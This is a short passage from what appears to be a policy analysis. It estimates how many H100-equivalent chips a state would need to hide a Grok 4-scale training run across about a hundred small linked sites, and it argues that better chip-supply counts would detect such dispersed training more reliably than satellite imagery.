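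If 100 small sites needed 2.5 times as much compute as a single site, 100,000 H100e would take about 14 months to repeat Grok 4's training, instead of six. To finish in six months, the state would need 250,000 H100e, or 11 percent of China's official total for June 2026, instead of less than 5 percent. Hiding the buildings would therefore require the state to divert far more chips from other uses. If Google's results hold for many more sites, the state would need much less extra compute.

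Current estimates of China's chip supply are too uncertain to reliably reveal a gap of 250,000 H100e, so better chip counts would help detect dispersed training more than sharper satellite images would. In most countries, a hundred small, linked AI sites under one owner would also attract attention, because such a network makes little economic sense. It would stand out less in China, where local governments have already built many small computing centers and the state openly wants to connect them.
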